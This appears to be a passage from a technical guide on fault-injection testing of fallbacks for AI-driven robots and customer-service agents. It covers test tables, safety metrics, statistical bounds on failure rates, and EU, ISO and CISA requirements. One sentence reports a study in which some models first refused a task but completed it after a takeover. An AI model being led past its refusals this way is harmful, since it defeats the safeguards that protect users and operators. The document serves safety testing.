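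| Fault | Driving: base at rest within | Moving the cup: arm still within | Evidence of a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated output | 1.4 s | 0.55 s | The motor log contains nothing from the broken reply |
| Missing `max_time` or arm target | 1.4 s | 0.55 s | The log shows a rejection, and no other part of the command reached the motors |
| Not-a-number speed or joint angle | 1.4 s | 0.55 s | Every value in the motor log is a real number within its limits |
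| Validator timeout | 1.4 s | 0.55 s | No unapproved command reached the motors, and the stop button still works |
| Frozen camera with new timestamps | 1.6 s | 0.75 s | An outside camera confirms the stop |
| Command delayed by 2 s | 1.4 s, and still at rest when the command arrives | 0.55 s, and still at rest when the command arrives | The log shows that the controller rejected the command as too old |
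| Lost acknowledgement of a finished movement | Already at rest, with no second drive in the next 60 s | Already still, with no second movement in the next 60 s | The log shows one execution of the command |
| Validator timeout and loss of Wi-Fi together | 1.4 s | 0.55 s | The robot stops without help from either |

The agent's limits depend on how long a customer can wait and how long other systems take to update. The values below are examples.

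| Fault | Creating or activating the record | Sending the email | Time limit | Evidence of a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated output | Record absent or inactive | No email | 60 s to report | The servers received nothing from the broken reply |
| Missing email address | No record | No email | 60 s to report | No invented address appears in any request |
| Not-a-number credit limit or sending time | Record absent or inactive | No email | 60 s to report | The log names the invalid field |
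| Validator timeout | Record unchanged | Email still a draft | 10 s to report | The gateway passed on no request |
| Frozen screen that shows an old record | Server refuses the old version number | Email still a draft | 60 s to read the record again | The next request contains the current version number |
| Request delayed until after a manager withdraws approval | Record unchanged | No email | Rejection on arrival | The server log shows the rejection |
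| Lost acknowledgement | One record, activated once | One email | 5 min | The tester counts records and emails |
| Lost acknowledgement while the lookup service is down | At most one record | At most one email | 5 min, then a person | The agent reports the outcome as "unknown" |

Each fault should be tested in more than one phase of a task because a system can pass at the start and fail later. In the SAFI study, for example, some models refused a task at first but finished it after a takeover.

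The seven single faults form 21 pairs, so testing each pair in two phases takes 42 tests, or 84 if the order of the faults matters. A team short of time should start with pairs in which one fault disables the response to the other. Pairs with a common cause come next, such as a power cut that takes down the Wi-Fi and the lights together.

The team also needs tests in which the robot should carry on. For example, the check for a frozen image should not stop the arm when a person stands motionless in front of a working camera.

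### Six measures that need each other

A system can do perfectly on any one measure and still be useless or dangerous.

| Measure | What to count | A bad system that can score perfectly |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions | Runs in which the system causes harm | A robot that always stops |
| Time to safe state | Time from the start of the fault until the system reaches the safe state | A robot that stops quickly for the faults it detects and misses the others, if the test leaves those out |
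| Fallback frequency | Fallbacks per run or per operating hour | A robot with no fallback |
| Wrong stops | Stops when nothing required one | A robot that never stops |
| Duplicate effects | Actions that took effect more than once | An agent that never sends anything |
| Tasks completed | Runs that reach the goal | An agent that reaches the right final state but sends every email twice |

Suppose a team tests three robots in 1,000 runs each, and 100 of each robot's runs contain a fault. The first robot always stops at the start. The second ignores faults, which causes harm in 40 runs, and it completes the other 960. The third detects 98 of the faults and stops, but it also stops in 18 runs without a fault, and it never resumes after a stop. One of the two faults it misses causes harm.

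| Robot | Harmful actions | Fallbacks | Wrong stops | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always stops | 0 | 1,000 | 900 | 0 |
| Ignores faults | 40 | 0 | 0 | 960 |
| Stops when it detects a fault | 1 | 116 | 18 | 883 |

Tests of fallbacks need to measure both harmful actions and completed tasks, because a robot that does nothing would score best on the first measure alone, and one that ignores faults would score best on the second. The count of harmful actions should include harm caused by a stationary robot, such as blocking a fire exit, so even a robot that does nothing may not get a perfect score.

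The third robot's wrong stops look rare in the test because the team injected so many faults. If only one run in 1,000 contains a fault in normal use, 100,000 runs will produce 98 correct stops and about 2,000 wrong ones, so 95% of the stops will be wrong. Operators who see that many false alarms may start to ignore them. CISA advises operators to compare an AI system's false positives with the base rate of true positives.

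Averages can hide the worst cases. If a robot takes 1.2 s to stop in 99 tests and 8 s in the hundredth, its average is under 1.3 s, which would meet the limit in the test table. The team should therefore also report the longest time, and count any run that never reaches the safe state as a failure.

### What 300 clean trials support

Suppose the team injects 300 faults and the fallback works every time. If it fails with probability p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on p:

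p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 in the 3/n bound comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For 300 trials without a failure, the bound on the failure rate is 1%. A fallback that failed more often than that would pass all 300 trials less than 5% of the time. The true rate may be far lower, but confirming that would take more trials.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
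|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% |

Whether a 1% failure rate is acceptable depends on how often the robot needs its fallback. If it needs the fallback once every 100 operating hours, the fallback will fail about once every 10,000 hours. A fleet of 100 robots that each work ten hours a day would have about one failure every ten days.

Fault injection is worthwhile because normal driving rarely triggers the fallback. By the same numbers, the robot would need its fallback only about three times in 300 hours of normal driving, and three successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 63%.

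One failure in 300 trials raises the bound to about 1.6%. To get back to 1%, the team would need about 470 trials in total, with no more than that one failure. If the team fixes the fault instead, the software has changed, and the old trials no longer count in full.

The 1% bound also applies only to the mix of faults tested. If the team divides its 300 trials equally among the 16 combinations in the robot's table, each gets about 19, and the bound for any single combination is about 15%.

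#### When 300 runs count as 19

The formula assumes that the trials are independent. If a simulator starts from the same state and produces the same result every time, 300 runs are really one trial. Partial repetition has a milder version of the same effect. Suppose the team uses 10 floor plans with m = 30 runs on each, and the results on the same plan have a correlation ρ. A common approximation for the number of independent trials is

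n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.5, the 300 runs are equivalent to about 19 independent runs, which again puts the bound at about 15%. The team can't estimate ρ from a clean record, because every result is the same. Running 300 different situations once each is therefore better than running 10 situations 30 times each.

The trials may also fail to represent the faults that occur in use. Testers inject faults that somebody has thought of, and nobody at Google had thought of blank policy fields. Simulated faults also tend to be cleaner than real ones. A simulated connection is often either up or down, whereas a real one may deliver one message in 20. A simulation may also assume that the floor is always dry and the brakes are always new. ActFovea stopped the robot in all 2,000 of its frozen-image runs, so the formula gives an upper bound of 0.15% on the failure rate. But those runs covered 40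 tasks in a simulator and can't establish that bound for real cameras.

An attacker can choose which fault to cause, so a bug that random faults would expose once in a million runs can appear in every run.

Teams can reduce these gaps by replaying faults recorded in real use and by checking the simulator's stopping distances against the real robot's. They should also repeat the tests whenever the model changes, including when the provider updates it. Even with these steps, the 3/n bound is not a guarantee.

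### Binding rules in the European Union

The EU's AI Act requires AI systems that it classifies as high-risk to be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies", according to the European Commission's online copy of *Article 15*. It also requires technical and organisational measures to achieve this. Backup and fail-safe plans are only examples of what redundancy "may include", so the Act leaves the method open.

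*Recital 75*, a passage from the Act's preamble reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, describes a fail-safe plan as a way to interrupt operation safely when an anomaly occurs or the system operates outside preset boundaries. This fits a software agent better than a drone, which cannot simply interrupt its flight.

The duties in Article 15 do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in the Act's Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* lists employment decisions, credit and critical infrastructure among the Annex III uses. It does not list creating customer records, so the customer agent is probably not high-risk.

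Besides changing the date for robots, the regulation moved machinery to a part of the Act where Article 15 no longer applies directly. The Commission must add matching requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. These requirements may well affect the example robot's model, because the new definition of a safety component includes any component whose failure endangers people, whatever its purpose.

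#### The Machinery Regulation as a test plan

The Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, according to the Northern Ireland Assembly. The regulation's requirements translate quite directly into tests. Under the European Union's text, neither a fault in a control system's hardware or logic nor a failed wireless connection may lead to a hazardous situation. The text also covers the return of power or the network, which is easy to forget in a test.

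| Requirement when power or the network fails, fluctuates or returns | Test on the example robot |
|---|---|
| No unexpected start | Restore the Wi-Fi while a dummy stands in front of the base, which must not move |
| A stop command already given must still take effect | Press stop, then cut the Wi-Fi before the base comes to rest |
| Nothing that the machine holds may fall | Cut the power while the gripper holds a full cup |
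| Protective devices must stay effective or give a stop command | Disconnect the collision sensor while the robot is driving |

The third test can fail after a category 0 stop, because some grippers open without power.

Where applicable, the user must also be able to test the safety functions, and the manufacturer must supply any special equipment needed for testing. Machines with self-evolving behavior must stay within their defined task and movement space. They must also record data on the safety-related decisions of their software-based safety systems and keep it for a year.

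The regulation doesn't specify a stopping time, a failure rate or a number of trials. It leaves the limits of the safety functions to the manufacturer's risk assessment. The manufacturer therefore has to decide what counts as hazardous and how much evidence is enough, even though the phrase "no hazardous situation" sounds absolute.

#### What standards add

Standards supply some of this detail. They are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them, but a machine that follows an officially recognized (harmonised) standard is presumed to meet the requirements that standard covers. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* notes that no such standards for AI exist yet under the Machinery Regulation, although the requirements still apply. Until such standards exist, the Omnibus lets manufacturers of high-risk AI machinery rely on standards recognized under the AI Act.

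ISO 10218:2025, the international safety standard for industrial robots, has one part for the robot and another for its installation in a workplace. Both cover stopping functions. The standard applies to a factory arm but may not apply to a robot that carries cups around an office. Even in a factory, the designer has to decide what a stop should do given the load and surroundings.

ISO 13849-2 is the related standard for testing control systems. A draft revision from ISO (2026) has sections on fault exclusions, which are faults that designers may leave out if they can justify it, and on soft errors, which are temporary errors in a chip's data. A table of injected faults should likewise give a reason for each fault it omits.

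### Official advice on AI failures

Government guidance is more specific about fallbacks than the AI Act, but it is voluntary. In its principles for industrial control, CISA recommends mechanisms that return any process using AI to conventional automation or manual control. It advises operators to set thresholds for this switch, for example when the AI's performance falls too low, and to add the AI's failure states to their safety and emergency procedures, including how to bypass or replace it. It also says that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such settings.

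It does not give values for the thresholds. Manual control is a weak fallback if nobody has practised it, and CISA warns that relying heavily on AI can cause staff to lose the skills they need when it fails. A test of a manual fallback should therefore include the operators and measure how long they take to gain control.

For software agents, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, tells organisations to anticipate what could go wrong. It also suggests considering simpler ways to handle repetitive tasks, or removing tasks of little value. TinyFish's *Five Eyes to Enterprises* quotes the guidance's central advice to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency. For the customer agent, this favours sending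 the welcome email last, even if some customers wait longer for it.
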